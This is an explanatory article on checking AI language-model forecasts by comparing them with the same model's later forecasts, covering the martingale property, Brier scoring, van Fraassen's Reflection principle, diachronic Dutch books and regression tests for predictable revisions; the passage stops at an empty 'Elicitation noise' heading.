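# Temporal consistency checks: supervising AI forecasts by the forecasts the same model makes later

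## What is a temporal consistency check, and what problem does it address?

A temporal consistency check tests an AI model's forecasts without waiting for the events to happen. The tester asks the model how probable a future event is, asks again after more information has arrived, and compares the two answers. A single change doesn't show that the model made an error, because new information should change a forecast. But over many questions, the increases and decreases should roughly cancel out (probability theorists call the exact form of this requirement the martingale property). If the later forecasts are higher or lower on average than the earlier ones, at least one of the two sets is probably biased.

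### The grading problem

Suppose that in October 2026 a language model gives a 30% probability that Cavendish bananas will fall below half of global banana exports before 2035. The 30% is invented, but the question comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), a study of how to test models whose answers nobody can verify.

Nobody can score the 30% forecast until the Cavendish loses its majority or 2035 arrives. By then the model will almost certainly be out of use, and anyone who needed the forecast to make a decision will already have made it. As Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, long-term questions matter a great deal for decisions, but their answers come too late to help evaluate a forecaster.

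One way around this is pastcasting, in which the tester has the model forecast questions that have already resolved, using only the information available before they did. Paleka and colleagues see two weaknesses in it. If the contents of the model's training data are unclear, the tester cannot rule out that the model has already read the answer. And some kinds of questions have no suitable past data, such as questions about pandemics before 2020. A third weakness is that a good record on questions that resolved within a few months does not show how well the same model forecasts nine years ahead.

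### Scoring a forecast after the event

A *forecast* is a probability (or an estimate of a quantity) that a model states on a given date for a fixed future event. The *outcome* is what happens, written as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and a question *resolves* when its outcome becomes known. A question must be worded precisely enough to resolve. For example, "half of banana exports" could mean half by weight or half by value. To avoid such ambiguity, Paleka and colleagues give each question a title, a body with detailed resolution criteria and a resolution date.

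Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all the questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - Y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast for question $i$ and $Y_i$ is the question's outcome. Lower scores are better. The 30% forecast scores $(0.30-1)^2 = 0.49$ if the Cavendish loses its majority and $(0.30-0)^2 = 0.09$ if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 on every question.

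The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really holds. The algebra is short. Someone who believes $p$ and states $q$ expects a score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

and the last term vanishes only when $q = p$. With a belief of 30%, honesty costs 0.21 in expectation. Shading the answer down to 10% in order to look decisive costs 0.25, and so does retreating to 50%.

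A good score depends on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given probability $p$ happen in a share $p$ of cases, so that about 30% of the events rated at 30% occur. *Discrimination* is how far the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose 30% of a set of questions resolve "yes". A forecaster who says 30% for every question is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and gets an average Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster splits the same questions into two equal piles and says 10% for one and 50% for the other, and those are the shares that resolve "yes". This forecaster is just as well calibrated, and better discrimination lowers the score to 0.17. A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example by saying 90% for everything that happens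 and 80% for everything that does not.

All of these measures need outcomes, and for the banana question there is none.

### Testing answers against each other

Fluri and colleagues proposed to stop asking whether an answer is correct and to ask whether several answers can be correct together. Their scheme is general. Take some inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ whose true answers $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ nobody knows. Sometimes a person can nevertheless see that if the inputs stand in a relation $P$, then the true answers must stand in a relation $Q$. A model $f$ is consistent with respect to that pair of relations if its own answers always obey it:

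$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

One of their examples concerns the 2026 football World Cup. A team must survive the group stage ($P$) to win the tournament ($Q$), so the probability of $P$ must be at least as high as the probability of $Q$. If a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, anyone could tell before the tournament began that at least one of the two numbers was wrong.

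When two forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Adjusting both equally to remove the contradiction moves them to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the adjustment improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the adjustment makes it wrong.

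One counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, but no number of passed checks shows that it makes no errors, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. Many language models also give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice with the same information, and this *elicitation noise* alone can break a strict rule. Paleka and colleagues therefore allow some slack when checking that the forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and count a failure only if the violation is at least as serious as forecasts of 50% and 60%.

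### Three kinds of check

The banana question can serve for all three kinds of consistency that matter here.

*Logical consistency* is agreement among forecasts that a model makes at one time for related questions. If the model gives a 30% chance that the Cavendish will fall below half of banana exports before 2035, it should give a 70% chance that it won't. Paleka and colleagues list ten such rules, including ones for paraphrases, "and" and "or" combinations, and conditional probabilities. A tester can check all ten in an afternoon.

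*Cross-date coherence* is agreement among forecasts that a model makes at one time for different target dates. An event that happens before 2030 also happens before 2035, so a model's forecasts are inconsistent if they give the event a 35% chance by the earlier deadline and 30% by the later one. Fluri and colleagues apply the same idea to quantities as well as probabilities. For example, the forecast number of people who will have climbed Everest by a given year cannot go down as the year moves later, and the forecast 100-metre world record cannot go up. Cross-date coherence is a type of logical consistency, but it has its own name because it is easy to confuse with temporal consistency, which also involves two dates.

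*Temporal consistency* is agreement, on average, between a model's current forecast of an event and the forecast it makes of the same event after getting more information. The target date stays the same. For example, the model gives 30% in October 2026 and 36% a year later, after another year of news about plant disease and trade. The *revision* is the later forecast minus the earlier one, here +6 percentage points. Only this check needs time to pass, or at least new information. A tester who doesn't want to wait can use pastcasting, which means showing the model the news up to one past date, taking a forecast, then showing it the news up to a later date and taking another. With either method, the same version of the model must make both forecasts, or the revision will mix the effect of new information with the effect of changes to the model.

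One of the ten logical rules in Paleka and colleagues' list comes close to the temporal check. Let $B$ be the banana event and $R$ some piece of news that may or may not arrive next year, say that a big supermarket chain switches to a rival variety. The rule is

$$F(B) = F(B \mid R)\,F(R) + F(B \mid \text{not } R)\,(1 - F(R)),$$

where $F$ is the model's forecast. A model that gives the news a 20% chance, and would put the banana event at 50% with the news and 25% without it, has to give 30% today. All four numbers come from the same day, however, and the news is hypothetical. In a temporal check the news is real, and so is the model's reaction to it. A model could describe its future reactions flawlessly and then react in some other way.

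Temporal consistency also differs from the World Cup case because it is a rule about averages. Fluri and colleagues mainly use "hard" rules, which hold in every instance, so each violation is a real error. A single revision from 30% to 36% does not violate temporal consistency, and neither does one from 30% to 90% if the news was dramatic. A tester needs many revisions before a pattern can count as a violation, and they must come from questions that do not all depend on the same piece of news. If the forecasts for 200 unrelated questions average 30% one October and 36% the next, the tester cannot tell whether the model began too low or ended too high, as in the election example.

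### Why the event has to stay fixed

Much everyday forecasting uses a rolling horizon, such as "within five years" or "over the next twelve months". Such questions are useless for a temporal check because the period they cover changes with the date they are asked. In October 2026, "within five years" means by October 2031, but a year later it means by October 2032. The two answers are forecasts of different events, so the difference between them is not a revision of the first forecast.

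If an event has a steady 5% chance of happening in any given year, the probability that it happens within the next five years is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. A good forecaster will give that same answer each year until the event happens. For the fixed question of whether it happens by October 2031, the right answer also starts at 23%, but after one year without the event it falls to about 19%, because only four years are left. The 5% chance that the event happens in that first year, which would send the forecast to 100%, balances this fall. A model that kept answering 23% to the fixed question would be wrong, even though 23% would still be the right probability for the next five years.

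Economists have dealt with this for decades. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, worked with a survey in which the bank Merrill Lynch asked fund managers every month for their forecast of UK inflation at one particular date, first about two years ahead, then one year and eleven months ahead, and so on down to one month. They contrast it with a Gallup survey that asked every month about inflation twelve months ahead. In their notation the revision is

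$$FR_{t,T} = F_t\pi_T - F_{t-1}\pi_T,$$

the forecast made at time $t$ of inflation at time $T$, minus the forecast of the same thing made one period earlier. $T$ appears in both terms. In the Gallup data it never does, because no two monthly answers concern the same date, and so the data contain no past revisions to examine.

The study of revisions as a test of forecasters owes much to Nordhaus (1987), who proposed in *Forecasting Efficiency* that the revisions in an efficient series of forecasts should be uncorrelated with one another. The term "fixed-horizon" has changed meaning since then. In the working-paper version, Nordhaus used it for successive forecasts of the same event. Later authors call these "fixed-event" forecasts and use "fixed-horizon" for forecasts of different events, each made the same length of time ahead. For example, Krüger and Plett (2022), in *Prediction intervals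 for economic fixed-event forecasts*, count successive forecasts of GDP growth in 2023 as fixed-event, and a daily forecast of the temperature twelve hours ahead as fixed-horizon.

### What takes the place of the outcome

In machine learning, a *label* is the correct answer that comes with an example. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, calls a check *label-free* if it needs only the model's own responses, with no outcomes and no human feedback. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied such a check to forecasts as far as ten years ahead. They asked a model for the probability that a stock's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years away would fall in various ranges, then computed whether someone betting at those probabilities could guarantee a profit whatever the return was. They needed no labels because the logical relations between the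 ranges were already known.

A temporal check uses the later forecast in place of the outcome. This substitution has some basis because, as Bakhshi and colleagues point out, the error in today's forecast equals the sum of all later revisions, provided the last forecast in the series is the outcome itself. Suppose the model's forecasts for the banana event are 30%, 36%, 25% and 60%, and then the event happens, which counts as 100%. The revisions are +6, −11, +35 and +40 percentage points, which add up to 70, the amount by which the first forecast fell short. The first revision is therefore part of the error, and it is available years before the rest.

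The later forecast is a poor label in some respects. It comes from the same model, so it can repeat the same mistake, and it is more useful than the earlier forecast only if the model has learned something in between. A label-free check also still requires waiting for the later forecast, unless a tester can reveal old information to the model step by step.

### Auditing and training

A comparison of a model's earlier and later forecasts can serve to evaluate the model or to train it. Andrews draws the same distinction for label-free checks in general, between evaluation and regularization (adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes). An auditor measures how well the forecasts agree without changing the model. A developer who trains on the comparison rewards agreement, for instance by adjusting the model so that its early forecasts move toward its later ones. A model trained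 this way may become more consistent for reasons unrelated to foresight, so an auditor learns less from its level of agreement than from the same level in a model that was not trained for consistency.

Yuan and colleagues use both observed outcomes and logical consistency to train a small language model to revise a larger one's forecasts. Their training loss has three parts of roughly equal weight. The first is the Brier score, which they compute only on questions with observed outcomes. The second is a penalty for contradictions, which also covers machine-written companion questions whose outcomes they do not directly observe. The third keeps the revised forecasts close to the originals.

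## Why should today's forecast equal the average of tomorrow's?

Auditors and developers who compare a model's earlier and later forecasts assume that the two should agree on average. A short proof shows that they should, but only for forecasters that learn in a particular way. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about the forecasters this proof doesn't cover.

### The proof

Suppose an election is a month away and a poll comes out tomorrow. Let $Y$ be the event that a certain candidate wins, and let $B_1, \ldots, B_n$ be the possible poll results, exactly one of which will occur. The law of total probability splits today's forecast $F_0$ into one part for each result:

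$$F_0(Y) = \sum_i F_0(B_i)\,F_0(Y \mid B_i)$$

The supermarket example above used the same rule with two possible pieces of news. Every number in it comes from today. To connect these numbers with tomorrow's forecast $F_1$, the proof needs an assumption about learning: when the result $B_i$ comes in, the forecaster's new forecast is the probability it already gave to $Y$ on the supposition of $B_i$. Philosophers call this *conditionalization*. If the forecaster learns this way, each $F_0(Y \mid B_i)$ in the sum is one of tomorrow's possible forecasts, and the sum is their average, weighted by how probable each one is today:

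$$F_0(Y) = \mathbb{E}_0[F_1(Y)]$$

This is the martingale property.

Say the poll is equally likely to move the forecast to 80% or to 40%. Then today's forecast must be 60%. In 100 such elections, the candidate wins 40 of the 50 with the good poll and 20 of the 50 with the bad poll, for a total of 60 wins. If a model assigns equal probability to forecasting 75% or 55% tomorrow, it should forecast 65% today, before the poll comes out.

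The argument also works over longer periods. If today's forecast is the average of next week's, and next week's is the average of the following week's, then today's is also the average of the following week's, and so on up to the outcome.

A forecast should still move when new information arrives. In the poll example, the forecast always moves from 60% to either 80% or 40%, and a model that stayed at 60% would be failing to use the poll. The movement also improves the forecast on average. At 60%, the expected Brier score is 0.24. After the poll, it is 0.16 if the forecast has risen to 80% and 0.24 if it has fallen to 40%, for an average of 0.20.

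*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the property to language models and describes it informally as a rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update. The paper's formula is right, but the informal version is too strong, because the property only requires the average revision to be zero. In the previous section's five-year question, the forecast falls from 23% to 19% in 95 cases out of 100 and jumps to 100% in the other five. Anyone can predict that the forecast will probably fall, yet the average revision is zero.

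The weights in the average are the forecaster's own probabilities, and they may be wrong. Suppose a model forecasts 60% because it thinks a good poll, which would move it to 80%, and a bad poll, which would move it to 40%, are equally likely. If the good poll turns up four times in five over many such elections, the model's later forecasts will average 72%, even though it never contradicted itself. Statistical tests on a record of real revisions can therefore detect mistaken expectations about the news as well as incoherence.

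### The reflection principle and the bets behind it

Bas van Fraassen argued for a closely related requirement in *Belief and the Will* (1984). His principle, which he called Reflection, says that if you suppose your later probability for an event will be $r$, your present probability on that supposition should also be $r$:

$$F_0(Y \mid F_1(Y) = r) = r$$

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) explains that if a forecaster obeys Reflection, its forecast today equals its expected later forecast. But a forecaster can meet this condition and still violate Reflection. Suppose a model today gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, and expects to give her either 80% or 40% tomorrow with equal probability. It also allows for the possibility that it will overreact to polls, so today it puts her chance at only 70% if tomorrow's forecast is 80%, and at 50% if tomorrow's forecast is 40%. Tomorrow's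 possible forecasts average 60%, so the model satisfies the martingale property for this one step, but it violates Reflection because it does not adopt those forecasts when it conditions on them.

Van Fraassen's argument for the principle uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a forecaster finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Briggs sets out arguments of this type in three premises, which for Reflection come to the following:

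1. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 70% is willing to buy or sell, for $70, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens (and likewise for other probabilities).
2. A forecaster who violates Reflection and bets this way will accept a Dutch book.
3. A forecaster who would accept a Dutch book has incoherent forecasts.

The model that suspects itself of overreacting can illustrate the second premise. Today a bookmaker buys from it, for $70, a ticket that pays $100 if the candidate wins, on the condition that they cancel the sale unless tomorrow's forecast is 80%. They also make a side bet: the bookmaker pays the model $5 if tomorrow's forecast is 80%, and the model pays the bookmaker $5 if it isn't. The model thinks both deals fair. If the forecast does reach 80%, the bookmaker sells the model an identical ticket for $80, which by then also looks fair. The model's gains and losses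 are:

| | Forecast reaches 80%, candidate wins | Forecast reaches 80%, candidate loses | Forecast does not reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket sold today for $70 | −$30 | +$70 | $0 |
| Ticket bought tomorrow for $80 | +$20 | −$80 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Some critics say that a sensible forecaster would foresee the trap and refuse the first bet. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla, 2023) rejects the second premise, because the loss is certain only if the bookmaker knows tomorrow's forecast without error. If the forecast is 80% but the bookmaker believes it is something else, he won't sell the second ticket, and if the candidate then loses, the model ends up $75 ahead. This objection matters a good deal for people, who have trouble knowing even their own degrees of belief, but less for a language model that writes its forecast down,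 although elicitation noise leaves some doubt about which number to count.

David Christensen objected that holding different views at different times is no more incoherent than two people disagreeing. In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, Skyrms (1993) traces this kind of scepticism to looking only at a pair of beliefs, today's and a later one. He argues that coherence is a property of a whole strategy for responding to whatever one might learn.

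Briggs accepts that coherence can extend over time but denies the third premise. Briggs's test is to hold a set of bets fixed and ask whether they would lose in every possible situation. If a forecaster gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110%, it will pay $110 for a pair of tickets that always returns $100, so its forecasts are incoherent. The bets against the overreacting model would not lose in every situation. If its forecast doesn't reach 80%, it makes only today's two bets and loses $5, but those two bets would have gained $75 if the forecast had reached 80% and the candidate had lost. According to Briggs, the bets reveal self-doubt, a suspicion that the later forecast will be bad, and that suspicion is sometimes correct.

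### When the later self knows less

The best-known counterexamples to Reflection are cases where a person has good reason to distrust a later opinion. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and know it. A year from now you will have forgotten this dinner and will remember only that you eat spaghetti about 10% of the time, so you will give a probability of 10% to having eaten it tonight. Reflection requires you to lower your probability to 10% now, even though you can see the spaghetti.

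In Christensen's example, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, you should already be 99% sure. A bookmaker who knew about the drug could certainly make money from you by trading before and after you took it, but raising today's forecast to 99% would not be a sensible way to protect yourself.

A later self can also be only slightly unreliable. Patrick Maher imagined a magician called Persi, who you are 90% sure knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so persuasive that if he reports heads, you will become certain of heads. On the supposition that this happens, your probability of heads today should be 95%, not the 100% that Reflection requires, because there is a 10% chance that he is guessing, and a guess is right only half the time.

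One supposed counterexample, described by Luc Bovens, is less convincing. A scientist thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and rightly. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence, provided she really expects the later doubts to rest on good evidence. By the same reasoning, a model that usually has to reduce its forecasts of dramatic events after reading more news should make lower forecasts from the start.

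In a later reply, van Fraassen (1995) compared most of the critics' cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would drive him mad. His new argument did not rely on Dutch books.

### The repaired principle

A common repair, described in *Superconditioning* (2024), limits Reflection to cases in which the forecaster gains information. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) discusses a version that does not apply when a person expects to lose information. Spohn (2023) adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes.

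Under Briggs's *Qualified Reflection*, a forecaster must defer to its later forecast if it is certain that it will conditionalize on whatever it learns and that whatever it learns will be true. The proof resembles the one for the poll. If the forecaster is certain it will conditionalize, then its present forecast given any body of evidence that would lead to a later forecast of $r$ is also $r$. Its present forecast given that the later forecast will be $r$ is an average of these numbers, so it equals $r$ too. The proof doesn't rely on bets, but it assumes that the forecaster knows its own present probabilities, that exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence will arrive, and that the forecaster is sure conditionalization is the right way to learn.

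Hardly anyone can be certain of those two things, so Briggs adds a version for forecasters who expect to make some mistakes:

$$F_0(Y \mid F_1(Y) = r) = r - D_r$$

Here $D_r$ is the amount by which the forecaster expects a later forecast of $r$ to be too high, given the evidence it will have by then. In Persi's case $D_r$ is 5 points, which gives the 95%. For the model that suspects itself of overreacting to polls, $D_r$ is 10 points when the forecast reaches 80%. If the suspicion is correct, that model has nothing to correct in today's forecasts and should work on how it reads polls. The formula follows from the rules of probability whatever the forecaster expects, so it adds no new restriction. But it shows how much slightly unreliable later forecasts should affect today's forecast.

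A forecaster who updates badly can still have a forecast today that equals the average of tomorrow's, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Briggs discusses Rational Joe, a character invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who expects to overrate his evidence as often and as badly as he underrates it. Joe's forecast today equals his expected forecast tomorrow, although he knows that tomorrow's may well be wrong.

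Under the repaired principle, a language model's second forecast must use all the information the first one used. A tester who adds the news of 2027 to the prompt should leave the news of 2026 in it. If the old articles no longer fit in the prompt and are dropped, the model is in the same position as Talbott's diner, and a gap between the forecasts is no evidence against the earlier one.

### When the only news is more thinking

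A forecast can change without new facts because the model has reasoned for longer. He et al. count such changes as revisions. They treat the start of a model's output as its earlier belief and the end as its later one, using "belief" loosely to mean whatever confidence the output expresses.

The proof from the poll doesn't cover this case, because standard probability theory assumes that a forecaster has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. A perfectly coherent forecaster would give probability 1 or 0 to the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7, without needing to calculate it. A forecaster with limited time might reasonably say 10% until it has done the calculation.

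*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory for reasoners of this limited kind. It describes the reasoner as a market that each day sets prices between 0 and 1 for tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket pays 1 if its statement is true, and a separate process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard and proves that such a reasoner has a form of the martingale property, in which the gap between today's price and today's expectation of a later price shrinks toward zero as the days go by. Roughly, if prices kept rising in a pattern that was easy to compute, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying early and selling late.

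This gives limited support for applying the requirement to longer thinking. The theorem is about the long run and does not limit the gap on any particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and the theorem does not imply that language models behave like logical inductors. Still, the reasoning behind it applies to simple patterns. We can't expect a model to anticipate a conclusion that takes hours of work to reach, but if its forecasts fall by five points on average whenever it thinks for longer, and the longer thinking makes them more accurate, it could subtract the five points at once without doing the thinking.

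### Do language models have beliefs that can change?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that norms for changing beliefs over time do not yet apply to language models. They distinguish this from breaking the norms, since a toaster isn't subject to norms of rationality and so can't break them. In their view, a model fine-tuned (trained further) to be truthful is subject to norms of coherence at a single time, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Developers can also change a model's answers over time by fine-tuning or editing it, but Hofweber and colleagues regard this as a change imposed from outside rather than the model's response to evidence. They also find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, because people get evidence by observing the world or learning from others, and a language model has no perception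 of its own.

This objection to treating retraining as Bayesian learning is reasonable, but it is weaker when the model stays fixed and a tester shows it the news up to one date, then up to a later one. The dated articles serve as evidence whether or not the model "believes" them. The fixed model turns any body of news into a forecast, so it is already a strategy in Skyrms's sense, and the martingale property specifies how its forecasts from shorter and longer bodies of news should be related. This requirement is close to the coherence at a single time that Hofweber and colleagues accept.

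Another argument relies only on calibration, so it applies whether or not the forecaster has beliefs or is rational. If a set of forecasts is calibrated, its average equals the share of the questions that resolve "yes". Two calibrated sets of forecasts for the same questions must therefore have the same average, apart from chance. If the averages differ by more than chance can explain, at least one set is miscalibrated.

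### When a newer model makes the later forecast

The calibration argument also works if the two sets of forecasts come from different models. This is useful for long-term questions, which outlast the models that first answer them. But calibration guarantees less than the martingale property does. Suppose an older model says 80% for half of the questions and 40% for the other half, and is calibrated. A newer model that lacks the older one's information says 60% for all of them, and is calibrated too. The averages agree, yet every revision is predictable, because the 80% forecasts fall by 20 points and the 40% forecasts rise by 20, even though the older model has made no mistake. At each level of the older model's forecasts, the newer model's average should match that level only if the newer model is calibrated on those questions taken separately.

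Whether an older model's forecasts should anticipate a newer model's therefore depends on what the retraining did. One of Briggs's own cases is similar. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university whose professors hold that people may choose what to believe, and expects that studying there would make her 90% confident that God exists. If she sees the course as a way to become better at judging evidence, she should defer to the person she would become. If she thinks it would ruin her judgement, she shouldn't, and if she expects a bit of both, she should defer in part. Retraining can likewise add knowledge, introduce a bias or do both. (It can also change a model's values, which raises separate questions.)

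The betting argument suggests counting successive models as one forecaster when the same party bets on both models' forecasts, because a sure loss requires someone who pays for both the earlier and the later bets. If two unrelated firms each trade on a different model, neither is sure to lose. But a firm that trades on the old model's forecasts this year and its successor's next year can lose money on the difference, just as a single forecaster would, so it has a reason to care about predictable gaps between the two.

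To find out where such a gap comes from, a tester can run both models on the later news. Suppose that in October 2026 the old model gave the banana event a 30% chance. A year later the new model gives it 41%, and the old model, given the same news, gives it 33%. Then 3 of the 11 points come from the old model's response to the news and 8 from the change of model. Only the 3 points belong in a check of the old model's temporal consistency, and the tester can measure them only if they can still run the old model.

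## How is a record of forecasts tested for predictable revisions?

An auditor asks one fixed model the same questions on several dates and records its forecasts in a table, with a row for each question and a column for each date. The simplest test is whether the average revision is close to zero. But a model can pass this test and still make predictable revisions, for example if its high forecasts later fall and its low ones rise by the same amount.

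The martingale property rules this out too, because revisions must average zero within any group of questions that the auditor could have picked out when the model made the earlier forecasts. If $F_t$ is the forecast at date $t$ and $\Delta_{t+1} = F_{t+1} - F_t$ is the revision that follows, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,g(F_0, \ldots, F_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}\,] = 0$$

for any function $g$ of the forecasts made so far. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, point out that different tests of the property come from different choices of $g$. Averaging the revisions means setting $g = 1$. The tests below replace it with the earlier forecast, the previous revision, and the earlier forecast's distance from 50%.

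### Comparing revisions with the earlier forecast

He and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the revision from the earlier forecast:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = a + b\,F_t + \text{error}$$

Their Martingale Score is the ordinary least-squares estimate of the slope,

$$\hat{b} = \frac{\sum_i (F_i - \bar{F})(\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})}{\sum_i (F_i - \bar{F})^2},$$

where $i$ runs over the questions and the bars mark averages. If the martingale property holds, the slope is zero apart from chance. A positive slope means that forecasts tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that they tend to move back toward the middle. With $a = 0.10$ and $b = -0.20$, for example, forecasts of 80% fall by six points on average and forecasts of 20% rise by six.

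The constant $a$ also matters, because if every forecast in the table rises by five points, the slope is zero and the fault shows up only in $a = 0.05$.

He and colleagues also considered predicting only the direction of each revision, but this ignored the revision's size and gave erratic results. Direction is also the wrong target in principle, because the martingale property restricts the average revision, not how likely a revision is to go up or down.

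### Comparing each revision with the one before

Suppose some news should raise a forecast from 30% to 50%, but the model closes only half of the remaining gap each month. Its forecasts go to 40%, 45% and 47.5%, so each revision is half the size of the previous one and has the same sign. To detect this kind of slow updating, an auditor can estimate

$$\Delta_{t+1} = a + c\,\Delta_t + \text{error}.$$

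A positive $c$ suggests that the model's forecasts adjust to news gradually, while a negative $c$ suggests that they move too far and then move back. The test needs at least three forecasts for each question.

Nordhaus ran 51 tests of this kind on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation between revisions. Traders with money at stake can also be slow to react to news. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, followed the prices of bets on 1,438 basketball games minute by minute on the prediction market Kalshi. When the state of play changed a team's chance of winning by ten percentage points, the price moved by only about 6.4 points in the same minute, and the shortfall predicted further movement over the next several minutes. To measure this, they needed a statistical model of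 basketball to supply the correct probability. Comparing revisions with one another doesn't require such a model, but it can't show how large the first reaction should have been.

Standard correlation tests are unreliable here because they assume that revisions are scattered more evenly than they are. Forecasts near 0% or 100% usually move very little, while those near 50% can move a lot. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated records of 100 questions from a perfectly rational forecaster, the ordinary correlation test gave a false positive in 67% of the records, and two common tests for longer patterns did so in all of them. Using margins of error that allow for uneven scatter ("heteroskedasticity-robust" ones) largely solves this problem.

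### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin start from the idea that a forecaster who keeps changing its mind should be learning something. They measure movement by the squared revision, $(F_{t+1} - F_t)^2$, and uncertainty by $F_t(1 - F_t)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Writing $p$ for the earlier forecast and $q$ for the later one, the proof takes two lines:

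$$(q-p)^2 - \big[\,p(1-p) - q(1-q)\,\big] = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2p-1)(p-q) \mid p\big] = (2p-1)\big(p - \mathbb{E}[q \mid p]\big) = 0$$

The first line is algebra, and the second is the martingale property. In the election example from the previous section, a poll moves a forecast from 60% to either 80% or 40%, so movement is 0.04 either way. Uncertainty falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.20, also a drop of 0.04.

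If the auditor follows a question until it resolves, uncertainty ends at zero, so expected total movement equals $F_0(1-F_0)$, where $F_0$ is the first forecast. For a question that starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's total movement on such a question has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Nine swings between 25% and 75% would exceed that limit, so one very erratic series can be suspicious by itself. No similar limit exists for series that move too little.

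Over many questions, the auditor can divide total movement by the total fall in uncertainty. The ratio should be near 1. Overreacting to news and neglecting earlier evidence tend to push it above 1, while underreacting and clinging to earlier views tend to push it below. Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 1.20 for 3,408 human forecasters who answered questions about geopolitical events, which means 20% too much movement. The ratio was 0.93 for a website's algorithm that estimates a baseball team's chance of winning during a game.

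This test can find a fault in well-calibrated forecasts. For example, a forecaster might receive a series of clues, each pointing to the right answer 75% of the time, and remember only the latest. The forecaster says 75% after a favourable clue and 25% after an unfavourable one. These forecasts are calibrated on every date, but after a forecast of 75%, the next one averages only about 56%. The forecasts keep moving, but uncertainty never falls because 75% and 25% are equally uncertain.

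Because of the factor $(2p-1)$, the test measures a tendency to move back toward 50%, so it cannot detect revisions that start from exactly 50%. A model whose forecasts all rise from 50% to 75% would pass, even though its average revision of 25 points shows that its revisions are predictable.

Augenblick and Rabin compared the tests on simulated forecasters with known faults. Every question started with a true probability of 50%, and each clue was right 75% of the time. The table gives the share of 100-question records in which each test reported a fault. The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds.

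| Simulated forecaster | Movement and uncertainty | Successive revisions | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives new clues 15% too little weight | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Gives new clues 20% too much weight | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Gives its previous forecast 5% too little weight | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Gives its previous forecast 20% too much weight | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starts at 60% instead of 50% | 6% | 6% | 52% |
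| Has no fault | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The movement test does best on the four faults of updating, the same faults that led its inventors to recommend it. They expect comparing successive revisions to work better when a forecaster overreacts and corrects itself at the next date. The simulated forecasters also received up to 100 clues per question, so an auditor with only two or three dates will detect much less.

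Opposite errors can cancel out in any of these tests. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A record that mixes quiet months with dramatic ones could therefore pass overall, so an auditor should test the quiet and dramatic months separately.

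The two regressions work unchanged for forecasts of a quantity, such as inflation. The movement test also needs the model's own variance for the quantity, because a large jump in the forecast may be reasonable if the earlier forecast was very uncertain. Expected squared movement should equal the expected fall in that variance.

### Elicitation noise

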